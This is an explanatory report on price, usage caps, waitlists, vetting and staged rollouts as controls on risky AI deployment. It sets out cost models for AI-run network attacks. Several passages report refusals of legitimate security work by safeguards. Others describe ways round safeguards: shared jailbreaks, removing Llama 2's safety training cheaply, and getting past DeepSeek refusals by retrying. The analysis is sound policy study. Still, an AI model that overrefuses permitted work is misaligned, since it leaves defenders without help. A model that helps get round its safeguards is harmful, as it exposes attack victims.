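# Price, waitlists and tiered access as controls on risky AI deployment

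## What access limits are and what they are meant to prevent

An access limit is any rule that restricts who may use an AI capability, how much they may use it, or when they may start using it. Developers of powerful AI systems set such limits by charging for use, capping it, putting applicants on a waitlist, checking who they are, or releasing a system to a small group first. They often cite safety as the reason.

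OpenAI, for example, limits who can use its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra to write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. An ordinary customer who asks for an exploit to test their own network will probably be refused. A firm that OpenAI has approved for the upper tier of Daybreak, its programme for security work, can get an answer to the same request from the same model, provided someone at the firm has switched on the setting that allows it.

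### Five limits and three kinds of harm

A price limits access to customers who are willing to pay it. Developers usually sell their models to businesses through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, and they bill by the token, a unit of text of roughly three quarters of an English word. A usage cap limits requests, tokens, spending or seats in a given period, and affects only customers who reach it. A waitlist makes applicants wait until the developer admits them, either as it chooses or as capacity allows.

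Under vetted access, the developer checks a user's identity and purpose before opening the system, or a less restricted version of it, to them. In a staged rollout, the developer releases a system to successively larger groups and decides between stages whether to continue, pause or withdraw it. That decision depends on the evidence gathered so far, and users admitted later may be no different from those admitted earlier.

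Developers combine these limits. An individual who wants OpenAI's less restricted settings for security work needs a paid plan, a physical security key and a successful identity check, and OpenAI warns that a purchase alone does not guarantee access. Price and vetting are therefore separate limits, even when the same customer faces both. Waitlists and staged rollouts are easier to confuse because both make people wait. A developer that admits the next thousand users because servers have become available is running a waitlist, even if it announces a staged rollout.

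The harms also have different causes. Some people deliberately misuse the system to do damage. Others mean no harm but carelessly give it a task or a permission it should not have. Undiscovered faults in the model or the product around it can hurt even careful users. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses related categories. It separates misuse from mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing it, and from misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent. The paper proposes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups to address misuse, and it lists staged deployment as a remedy for mistakes.

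| Limit | Selects on | Deliberate misuse | Accidents by careless users | Faults nobody has yet found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Willingness to pay | Keeps out those who cannot pay | Fewer casual users | Little effect |
| Usage cap | Volume | Slows attacks that need many requests | Bounds the size of one accident | Slows the damage |
| Waitlist | Time | Delays it | Little effect | Helps if the developer uses the delay |
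| Vetted access | Identity and purpose | Its main target | Helps if the checks cover competence | Little effect |
| Staged rollout | Evidence gathered so far | Helps if misuse shows up early | Reveals common errors while users are few | Its main target |

The limits could have these effects, but there is little evidence of how large some of them are in practice.

### Structured access and the gradient of release

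All five limits work only if the developer still holds the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases its account of safe deployment on this condition. A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that people can inspect and copy. It is also a tool that people can use by running it on a suitable computer. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the tool through a service it controls. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

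The arrangement needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building another one. Shevlane divides use controls into those built into the software and those that are part of the access procedure, such as vetting, tiers for different kinds of user and query quotas. The five limits are procedural controls. Quotas also obstruct distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities.

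Shevlane thinks developers cannot get the same result by publishing a dual-use model, one with both protective and harmful uses, with something left out, because there is no point at which users know enough for the good applications and too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive output, by releasing it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get nothing from the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane's other objections are that developers cannot take back published information and that recipients can pass it on.

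*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and all other components. A developer can also gate hosted, API or downloadable release by admitting only selected users. More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but gives the developer less control over its use. A leak can also turn a hosted system into a downloadable one. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

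All five limits stop working once people can download the model's weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer hosting a model can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the protections, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer can do none of this for a downloaded copy. The price of use falls to the cost of running the hardware, and the developer cannot cap requests that no longer pass through its servers. A queue or an identity check can delay the first download, but the first recipient can send the file to anyone. A developer who finds a fault at the second stage of a rollout cannot recall the copies from the first. A determined user can also remove the model's trained refusals. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model (one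 whose parameters anyone can download and run), for less than $200 of computing.

Some barrier remains. Solaiman notes that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to run the largest models. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, makes a broader point in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues. He writes that people may still be unable to use an openly licensed system if they lack the data, computing infrastructure and expertise to operate it. This barrier works like a price, since it favours those with resources. But the developer does not set it, cannot make exceptions, and cannot stop it from falling when hardware gets cheaper or another company offers to run the model.

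### A formula for expected harm

A simple product helps to keep the effects of the limits apart:

**expected harm = number of harmful users admitted × uplift per user × damage per unit of uplift**

Uplift is how much a tool adds to what a person could do without it. If a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, the tool provides no uplift, and limiting access to it prevents no harm.

Price and vetting reduce the number of harmful users admitted. A usage cap reduces uplift, because a user who can send only a few hundred requests gets less help than one who can send a million. A waitlist reduces the number of harmful users for as long as the queue lasts. It can also lower the damage per unit of uplift, if defenders use that time to fix weaknesses that attackers would have exploited. A staged rollout keeps the number of users small at first, and the developer can use what it learns in that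 time to reduce uplift or the damage per unit of uplift.

In this multiplication, the figures for uplift and damage have to describe the people who get past the limit, who may well be more capable than the average attacker. Suppose a high price deters 900 of 1,000 would-be attackers. If the attackers are all alike, expected harm falls by 90%. If the 100 who can pay would have caused 80% of the damage, it falls by only 20%.

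The formula fits deliberate misuse best, though it also covers accidents if "harmful users" includes careless ones. It handles undiscovered faults badly because nobody can estimate their damage in advance. This is a reason to stage a release, since the developer can take a first measurement while few people are exposed. The formula also leaves out benefits, so a model that nobody may use scores zero for harm even though it helps nobody.

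### Access limits and safeguards

Safeguards are the trained refusals and automatic filters that stop a model from helping with certain requests. They depend on what a request contains, whereas access limits depend on who is asking, how often, or when. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used both in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that hand certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 had an access limit that restricted it to vetted users.

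OpenAI screens requests about hacking with filters outside the model and also trains the model to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as those for exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% for approved customers with the filters off, so training accounted for nearly all the refusals of these requests. The test excluded routine defensive work, where OpenAI acknowledges that the filters also block legitimate tasks.

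In the formula, a safeguard lowers uplift for everyone, including honest users. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had been "deliberately more conservative" with Fable 5, so some legitimate scientific and security work might also go to the weaker model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. This is why, in the opening example, a customer who passes an access check gets reduced refusals, a setting with fewer safeguards on the same model. Safeguards can also inform access decisions. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting access for users who often trigger safety monitors.

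It matters whether safeguards or user vetting is preventing misuse, because they fail differently. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, can share it with every other account holder, whereas a false identity gets one account through vetting.

### Safety, scarcity and marketing

An access limit can reduce harm even if it was introduced for another reason. In one of the first cases of structured access, OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 only through a controlled service. Shevlane notes that it did so partly for commercial reasons and partly because it worried that people would use an open version to mass-produce disinformation.

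The fullest dispute about motives concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to a selected group of organisations. Anthropic said the model was unusually good at finding security weaknesses, and that companies needed time to patch their defences before attackers could use it. *Release tension* (2026), a news analysis from the following week, set out what AI companies gain from such restrictions apart from safety. Rivals cannot query a restricted model, so they cannot distil it. A closed list also let Anthropic add customers only when it had enough computing power to serve them. Computing power was scarce, and the company had recently begun to limit use of its chatbot at certain times of day. It priced Mythos at five times its best public model, which suggested that Mythos was expensive to run. Makers of independent software tools struggle to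 support a model they cannot access, which may push customers towards the developer's own products. The exclusivity was also good advertising, and the board of one Asian bank called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access.

Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that Anthropic said it restricted access purely for safety, while sceptics suspected that it could not handle the demand. US officials had similar doubts. They opposed a plan to admit roughly 70 more companies and believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

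*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likening Anthropic's warnings to announcing a bomb and then selling the shelter, which he called "clearly incredible marketing". Altman was not a neutral observer. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had said it too would release a model with strong hacking abilities only to vetted users.

Outsiders have trouble telling why a company limits access because different motives lead to the same visible act. A company that fears misuse, one that is short of chips and one that wants to look formidable would all publish a short list of customers. The company holds the facts that could distinguish these motives, such as how busy its servers are. It may also have more than one motive. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe the safety reasons they give, and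 that the resulting policies keep turning out to be good for business. If that is right, a policy can be both sincere and commercially useful, so proof of one would not disprove the other.

The terms of a limit give some indirect evidence of the motive behind it. A company that only wanted to ration computing power would have no reason to ask what paying customers meant to do with the model, so checks on purpose suggest a safety motive, though a company selling exclusivity might run them too. Timing is also evidence, because a safety limit should loosen when safeguards are ready or defenders have caught up, whereas a capacity limit should loosen when new machines arrive. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, with new safeguards, two months after announcing Mythos Preview. This fits the company's safety explanation, but it would fit a capacity explanation about as well if Anthropic had added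 servers in the meantime. *Behold Mythos!* mentions the scepticism about Anthropic's emphasis on safety and still judges it reasonable to limit distribution of the full model while security teams continue their work.

While an access limit is in place, it prevents the same harm whatever the developer's motive, but the motive affects how long the limit lasts. A developer that restricts a model because it is short of chips can be expected to lift the restriction when the chips arrive, whether or not the danger has changed.

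## Price as a barrier

The argument that a high price makes a risky capability safer rests on three premises: people who would do harm with the capability can pay less for it than people who would use it well, the price stays high for as long as the danger lasts, and nothing cheaper does the same job. If all three hold, a developer can raise its price until the harmful users give up, and most legitimate customers will still be buying. But if harmful users can outbid legitimate ones, a higher price drives out legitimate users first. If the price soon falls, or a cheaper tool exists, the people it drives out can soon get the capability anyway.

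### Who will pay most

The economist Martin Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...*, asked when a price gets a scarce good to the right people. He was not writing about AI or harm, but his model shows what a price sorts people by.

It has a fixed supply of some good, and people who differ in how much they need it and in how much an extra dollar matters to them (more to the poor than to the rich). Ideally everyone would get the average amount, adjusted up or down for how far their own need is from the average. An equal ration ignores need altogether. Under a market price, people who need the good more buy more of it, but so do people who simply have more money. Weitzman scores each method by its average squared distance from the ideal and arrives at this comparison:

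**advantage of price over rationing = V(need) − B² × p² × V(value of a dollar)**

V is the variance, a measure of how widely something differs from person to person. The market price is p, and B measures how sharply people cut their purchases as the price rises. A positive result means price does better than rationing, which happens when needs vary widely and incomes are fairly equal. Rationing does better when needs are similar or incomes are very unequal. Because the price is squared, doubling it quadruples the error from unequal incomes, all else equal. This is a problem for a seller who raises the price to get a better selection of customers.

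Weitzman admits that his definition of "need" is a stipulation. He measures it by how much someone buys compared with other people on the same income. By that measure, a ransomware gang that badly wants a hacking model needs it more than a school that only mildly wants it to test its network. So a price can serve those with the greatest need better than rationing does and still serve the most dangerous customers first. For a price to improve safety, harmful users have to want the model less than others do, or have less money.

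A high price probably deters some people who would misuse a model. A bored teenager who would deface a website for fun may not spend $500 on it. But a criminal who expects to profit from an attack can treat the model as a business expense, and an intelligence service has a state budget. Meanwhile, some of the most useful customers cannot make money from their work. An unpaid volunteer who fixes a flaw in free software may protect thousands of companies that use it.

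### What an attack costs and what it earns

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has produced a rare estimate of what an AI-run attack costs. Its December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

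The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the figures do not show what an ordinary customer could do. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they started like an attacker who had a foothold in the network but no login credentials. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A real attack would presumably fail more often, so each success would cost more. However, the institute regards the results as a minimum for what these models can do.

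In this example, all the numbers except the $168 are illustrative. Suppose that a run against a real company costs $168, succeeds 1% of the time and yields $100,000 when it does. An average run is worth $1,000 to the attacker, a profit of $832, so the seller would have to raise the price about sixfold to make the attack unprofitable. Suppose also that a small hospital would gain $500 by running the same model against its own network to find weaknesses. The hospital would give up once the price had risen about threefold.

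| Price of a run | Multiple of $168 | Defender (a run is worth $500) | Attacker (a run is worth $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $168 | 1 | Buys | Buys |
| $336 | 2 | Buys | Buys |
| $504 | 3 | Stops | Buys |
| $840 | 5 | Stops | Buys |
| $1,008 | 6 | Stops | Stops |

Between threefold and sixfold, the increase does more harm than good, since the defender has gone and the attacker has not.

With other numbers, buyers would drop out in a different order as the price rose. A large bank might value a test of its own network at far more than $1,000 and keep buying after the attacker stopped. An attacker who also had to spend $600 a run on laundering money and avoiding detection would drop out at $400, before the hospital. If only one run in 1,000 succeeded, the attack would already be unprofitable at $168, and if one in ten did, the seller would have to raise the price about sixtyfold to make it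 unprofitable. Nobody has published reliable figures for any of this. But attackers have an advantage over defenders when the price goes up, because they can move to richer victims, while the hospital still has only its own network to protect.

A developer could charge defenders, such as the hospital, less. OpenAI does something like this with a $1 billion programme of credits and support, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. But someone then has to vet customers to decide who counts as a defender.

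### What sellers charge for restricted models

OpenAI began selling GPT-6-Cyber, a restricted model for security work, on 5 November 2026. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* gives its price as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. Falcon Internet lists the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20. The restricted model costs twice as much as Astra and five times as much as Sol. Customers pay only $2 per million tokens for input that the system has recently processed and stored, which lowers the bill for long tasks that reuse the same material.

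If a GPT-6-Cyber run used as many tokens as the Zero Energy runs, charging double would bring its cost to about $336. Both the hospital and the attacker in the example would still buy at that price. With Anthropic's fivefold premium for Claude Mythos Preview, only the attacker would still buy.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI relied on price to keep attackers out. Anthropic chose which customers could use Mythos Preview. To buy GPT-6-Cyber, an organisation needs a place in Daybreak Red, the upper tier of OpenAI's security programme, and separate approval for the model. OpenAI warns both organisations and individuals that a purchase does not guarantee access. A customer without Red approval gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, however much they spend.

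OpenAI also forbids approved customers from reselling their access or passing it on to outsiders. Weitzman discusses a similar question about ration tickets. The usual economic argument is that letting people trade tickets makes everyone better off, because those who give one up get paid for it. But the goods may then not reach the people who need them most. Trade in vetted access would have a further problem, because the victims of any resulting attack would have no part in the sale. It would also make access depend on price again.

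A model's list price is a poor guide to the cost of an attack, because sellers charge by the token and models differ in how much they achieve per token. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests the security firm ran with OpenAI. On one set of 226 hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token and solved about 2.5 times as many challenges. If the two models used similar numbers of tokens, each solved challenge cost about the same with either model, and Astra's higher list price was no extra obstacle to an attacker.

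### How fast the price of an ability falls

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices of economy models halved every 1.10 years and those of mid-tier models every 1.55 years.

The price of a fixed level of ability falls faster still, because newer models do more for the same money. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracked the price of matching leading models' earlier scores on six benchmarks. It fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on those questions. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens. The data end in early 2025, and Epoch AI cautioned that the steepest falls were recent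 and might not last.

Later estimates of how fast prices fall are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's benchmark data, finds that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It also cites earlier work in which the cost of solving a problem fell about 25-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold on another.

Part of the fall comes from models that need fewer tokens. The writer Toby Ord argued that the newest training methods work mainly by getting models to produce longer outputs, which would leave customers with a lasting extra cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability still falls fast. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises one of Epoch's comparisons, in which OpenAI's o4-mini, on a high-effort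 setting in April 2025, used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score on a low-effort setting with 5 million tokens.

These benchmarks test science and mathematics, and the price of hacking ability may fall at a different rate. It also fell in the Zero Energy results, though, where the median cost of a break-in was 61% lower with GPT-6.2 Astra than with its predecessor. To deter the attacker, the seller in the example would have needed to raise the predecessor's price of $429 a run 2.3-fold, but would need to raise Astra's price of $168 sixfold.

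If the price of an ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a sixfold increase is erased in 9 to 13 months. But the attacker is deterred for much less time, because a run that starts at $1,008 becomes profitable once the price falls below $1,000. To deter this attacker for a full year, the seller would have to start at $5,000 to $10,000 a run, 30 to 60 times the original price. A developer can refuse to cut the price of its own model, but it cannot control what others charge for the same ability.

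### Cheaper substitutes

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on hacking tasks. The open models performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were much cheaper than the Claude models they were paired with. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The institute also ran the models on longer attacks against simulated networks, using up to 100 million tokens per run. A full run cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

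The $1.19 figure makes DeepSeek V4-Pro look more useful to attackers than it is, because a cheap run has little value if it stalls halfway through a network. On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking even when it came out. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 had. The institute also warned that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

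The protection a high price gives therefore depends on the attack. If the attack requires the newest closed model, attackers may have no cheap alternative for several months. If an older model is good enough, they already have a cheap alternative with few safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Attackers can also hire human hackers instead of paying for a model. The institute estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Once a developer charges more than an attacker would pay for 20 hours of an expert's time, raising the price further prevents little, as long as there are experts for hire. Higher prices also don't stop attackers who use stolen accounts, since they pay nothing.

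### Where a price helps

Price works best against abuse that earns very little each time and depends on volume. A scam message of 300 tokens costs about 1.5 cents to write with GPT-6 Astra and 0.6 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol, counting only the output. A sender who earns one cent per message on average would lose money with Astra and make money with Sol. However, scammers can write convincing messages with far cheaper models. A high price gives more protection where each attempt needs an expensive model and brings in only a few dollars, as when someone tries to break into thousands of small firms in turn.

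Payment also makes users easier to trace. Investigators can usually trace a card or bank account to its owner, and a developer that bans a customer can refuse the same card on a new account. A $1 payment is as traceable as a $1,000 payment, so this is a reason to charge for access but not to charge a lot.

A high launch price can also limit the number of users while the developer is still finding faults, as the price of Tesla's driver-assistance software may have done. If the developer fixes the faults it finds before cutting the price, most users never encounter them. However, the early buyers are keen and well-off but not necessarily careful, so a developer that wants careful people to go first has to select them in some other way.

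### A tax equal to the harm

Economists have long had a price designed to deter the right people, the Pigouvian tax, which is named after Arthur Pigou and charges for each use an amount equal to the harm it does to others. Suppose the attacker's runs in the example do $3,000 of damage each on average, counting both the stolen money and the repairs, while the hospital's runs do none. The tax would raise the attacker's cost per run from $168 to $3,168, which would make the attacker stop, while the hospital would carry on because its runs would still cost $168.

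A seller cannot charge this way because it sells the same tokens to both customers and does not know which is which. It could add the average harm to everyone's bill, but if one run in 100 is an attack, that adds only $30, and the resulting price of $198 deters neither customer. To charge each customer for their own harm, the seller would have to find out what each one intends to do, and if it learned that one was planning a break-in, it should refuse the sale rather than add $3,000 to the bill.

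Sellers also have little reason to include the cost of attacks in their prices, because the victims bear it unless a law or a court makes the seller pay. Sellers set prices based on what the AI model costs to run, what customers will pay and what competitors charge. They also keep the revenue, including what attackers spend. Weitzman leaves the use of revenue out of his economic model, but warns that it might be the most important consideration of all. A government that taxed harm could spend the money on compensating victims or helping the hospital defend itself.

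## Usage caps

A usage cap limits how much each customer can use, whereas a high price alone doesn't limit customers who can afford it. The cap is the same for rich and poor customers unless the developer sells a higher one.

### The token bucket

Anthropic limits the rate of requests to its API with a method called the token bucket, according to its *Rate limits*. Each customer has a bucket of permits (the "tokens" in the method's name), which refills at a fixed rate until it is full. Each request uses some permits, and a customer whose bucket is empty has to wait. A permit can stand for a request or for a token of text. If permits stand for tokens of text, a long request uses more of them than a short one.

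Take a limit of 60 requests a minute, with a bucket that holds 60 permits and gains one every second.

1. The customer starts with a full bucket and sends 40 requests at once, which leaves 20 permits.
2. Ten seconds later the bucket holds 30.
3. The customer sends 30 more requests and empties it.
4. Half a second later they try again. The bucket is still empty, so the server refuses the request, and they have to wait another half-second.
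5. If they then send nothing for an hour, the bucket fills up in the first minute and gains nothing after that.

The customer can send at most 60 + t requests in any period of t seconds. That is 120 in the first minute, twice the nominal limit, but only 3,660 in the first hour, barely above the nominal 3,600. The bucket's size limits bursts, and the refill rate limits volume over a day or a month. A simpler counter that reset every minute would let a customer send 120 requests within a second, 60 just before the reset and 60 just after, whereas the bucket allows 61. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 a minute as one a second, which leaves almost no room for bursts.

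Anthropic sets separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens. OpenAI also restricts how fast a customer's traffic may grow. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises customers who send more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Failed requests count towards OpenAI's per-minute limits, so a customer gains nothing by retrying repeatedly.

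### Ceilings that rise with payment

These per-minute limits are generous, so the monthly spending cap is the main restriction on small customers. On OpenAI's lowest paid tier, a customer may send GPT-6 Astra 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute, but may spend only $500 a month. At Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, a customer who generated text at the full rate would reach that cap in ten minutes.

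The three largest American developers all raise a customer's usage caps as the customer builds up a history. The figures for Google date from July 2026.

| Developer | Tier | How a customer qualifies | Monthly ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free | Supported country | $100 |
| OpenAI | Build | $5 of credit bought in total | $500 |
| OpenAI | Launch | $100 of credit | $5,000 |
| OpenAI | Grow | $500 of credit | $200,000 |
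| Google | Tier 1 | Active billing account | $250 |
| Google | Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days since first payment | $2,000 |
| Google | Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |
| Anthropic | Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 |
| Anthropic | Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 |
| Anthropic | Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 |

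An OpenAI customer can raise their ceiling from $500 to $200,000 by buying $500 of credit, so the lower ceiling only briefly holds back anyone with a modest budget. Google's 30-day wait is harder to get past. It probably works best against someone using a stolen card, because the card's owner has a month to notice the charges. Google also limits spending in any ten-minute period to $10 on Tier 1 and $200 on higher tiers. Anthropic may start new customers below the limits in the table, which it describes as part of its fraud and abuse prevention.

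Subscribers to chat apps have allowances instead. Anthropic gives paying users of Claude one allowance that resets every five hours and another that resets every week, though "verified" accounts on its Ultra plan have no five-hour limit. In June 2026 OpenAI let subscribers to two of its ChatGPT plans send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which the app switched them to a smaller model. Under a message cap, a one-line question counts as much as a long piece of research. Using GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Work and Codex tools draws on a shared allowance, and tasks with long inputs or many steps use more of it.

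### Volume harms and single-answer harms

Some harms grow with every request. A spammer wants millions of messages, a criminal looking for weak servers wants to scan as much of the internet as possible, and a company distilling a rival's model needs a large collection of its outputs. Other harms require only one good answer, such as working code to exploit a particular flaw or the step a would-be poisoner could not work out.

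Suppose a developer caps each account at 50,000 requests a month. A spammer who needs 10 million must run 200 accounts, or use one and settle for 0.5% of the volume. This makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, since copying campaigns have run through many accounts at once. Someone who needs one answer uses 0.002% of the allowance and may never learn that there is a cap. If the developer halved the cap, the spammer would need 400 accounts, and the person with one question would still be unaffected.

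Caps as high as those in the table do little to limit even the volume of misuse. A 300-token scam message from GPT-6 Astra costs 1.5 cents, so OpenAI's $500 monthly ceiling allows about 33,000 messages a month, and its $200,000 ceiling allows about 13 million.

An attack carried out by an AI agent falls between the two kinds, because it takes many requests to do one piece of damage. The median successful break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra in the AI Security Institute's tests cost $168, so a customer with a $500 ceiling could pay for two such runs a month. The run took 15.4 hours and cost less than $2 every ten minutes, which is well under even Google's lowest limit. A developer relying on a spending cap alone would have to set it below $168 a month to stop the attack, which would also cut off a great many ordinary businesses. The institute had switched off safeguards that an ordinary customer would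 face, and in practice those safeguards would have to stop this attack.

Caps help protect safeguards by slowing the search for jailbreaks. An attacker may have to try thousands of wordings, and one who needed 100,000 attempts would take two months under a cap of 50,000 a month. But once someone finds a wording that works, anyone who copies it needs only one request.

Usage caps can also limit the harm from accidents that involve many repeated actions. If a company's agent gets stuck in a loop and sends the same email to customers all night, a cap limits how many they receive. But a cap may not stop an agent from deleting a database, which may take only one command. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers set their own spending limits below the official ceiling, and a careful company can use these to contain runaway loops.

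### Caps in OpenAI's GPT-3 programme

OpenAI began giving developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, initially through a waitlist, and placed caps on both developers and their apps' users. According to Packt's *Going live*, a chapter from a guide for programmers, an app counted as live once it served more than five people, including the developer's own colleagues. Developers needed OpenAI's approval to go beyond five, and those who went ahead without it could lose access immediately and perhaps permanently.

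To get approval, developers had to add their own protections. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) gives rate limits, user verification and human review as examples. By then more than 300 apps were using the model, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day. A limit on the developer's account was not enough, because one account might carry the traffic of thousands of users, and a spammer among them would barely change the total. OpenAI still sets its API limits by organisation and project, but it now only suggests that developers limit each user and apply a hard cap or manual review to those who exceed the limit.

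OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists token quotas and rate limits among the processes that "help keep a pulse on usage", which suggests that OpenAI valued them partly for monitoring. It also mentions rate limits meant to curb spam and misleading content. By then OpenAI had caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. A rate limit can slow down those who were promoting dubious medical products, but it does much less about those who were acting out racist fantasies with the model, since one person can do that in a few dozen messages. Three months later Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold language models, published joint recommendations. These recommendations, recorded in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), included rate limits as one way to enforce rules on use, alongside content filters, approval of apps and monitoring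 for unusual activity.

### Limits on the number of people

A developer can also cap the number of people in an approved organisation who may use a system. Anthropic does this for security work, where its models refuse fewer requests from approved users. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets a limit of 75 people for Red Team Access, which is for teams that attack networks with the owner's permission. The limit is 25 for Specialized Access, which covers tests of systems such as power grids. Defense Access, the lowest tier, has no default limit.

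Anthropic checks the organisation and the person who applies. After approval, the organisation's administrator adds the other users without a new application for each one. Without a seat limit, one approval could extend to thousands of employees whom Anthropic knows nothing about. On the two capped tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application, and every administrator takes up a seat. If the organisation exceeds its limit, for example by adding a 76th person when the limit is 75, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

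Suppose, for illustration, that each user independently has a 0.1% chance per year of abusing the access or losing control of their account. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then 2.5% with 25 users, 7% with 75, and 63% with 1,000. So unlike the other caps, a seat limit reduces the number of harmful users in the formula for expected harm.

The seat limit applies to each organisation separately, so if Anthropic approved 1,000 organisations for Red Team Access, up to 75,000 people could have it. It also doesn't restrict how much each person can do, and one employee can run many agents. But where a single answer is enough to cause harm, a seat limit is more useful than a cap on requests, because it reduces the number of people who can ask.

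### Rationing and detection

Most caps on volume probably exist because computing power is scarce. In May 2026 Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for paying subscribers. It also stopped lowering limits at peak hours for two of its plans and raised API limits for its Opus models. It attributed these changes to new computing capacity, including a deal for a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 chips. A week later it also raised weekly limits by 50% in a promotion (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). Anthropic probably would not have relaxed these limits for a promotion if it relied on them to prevent misuse.

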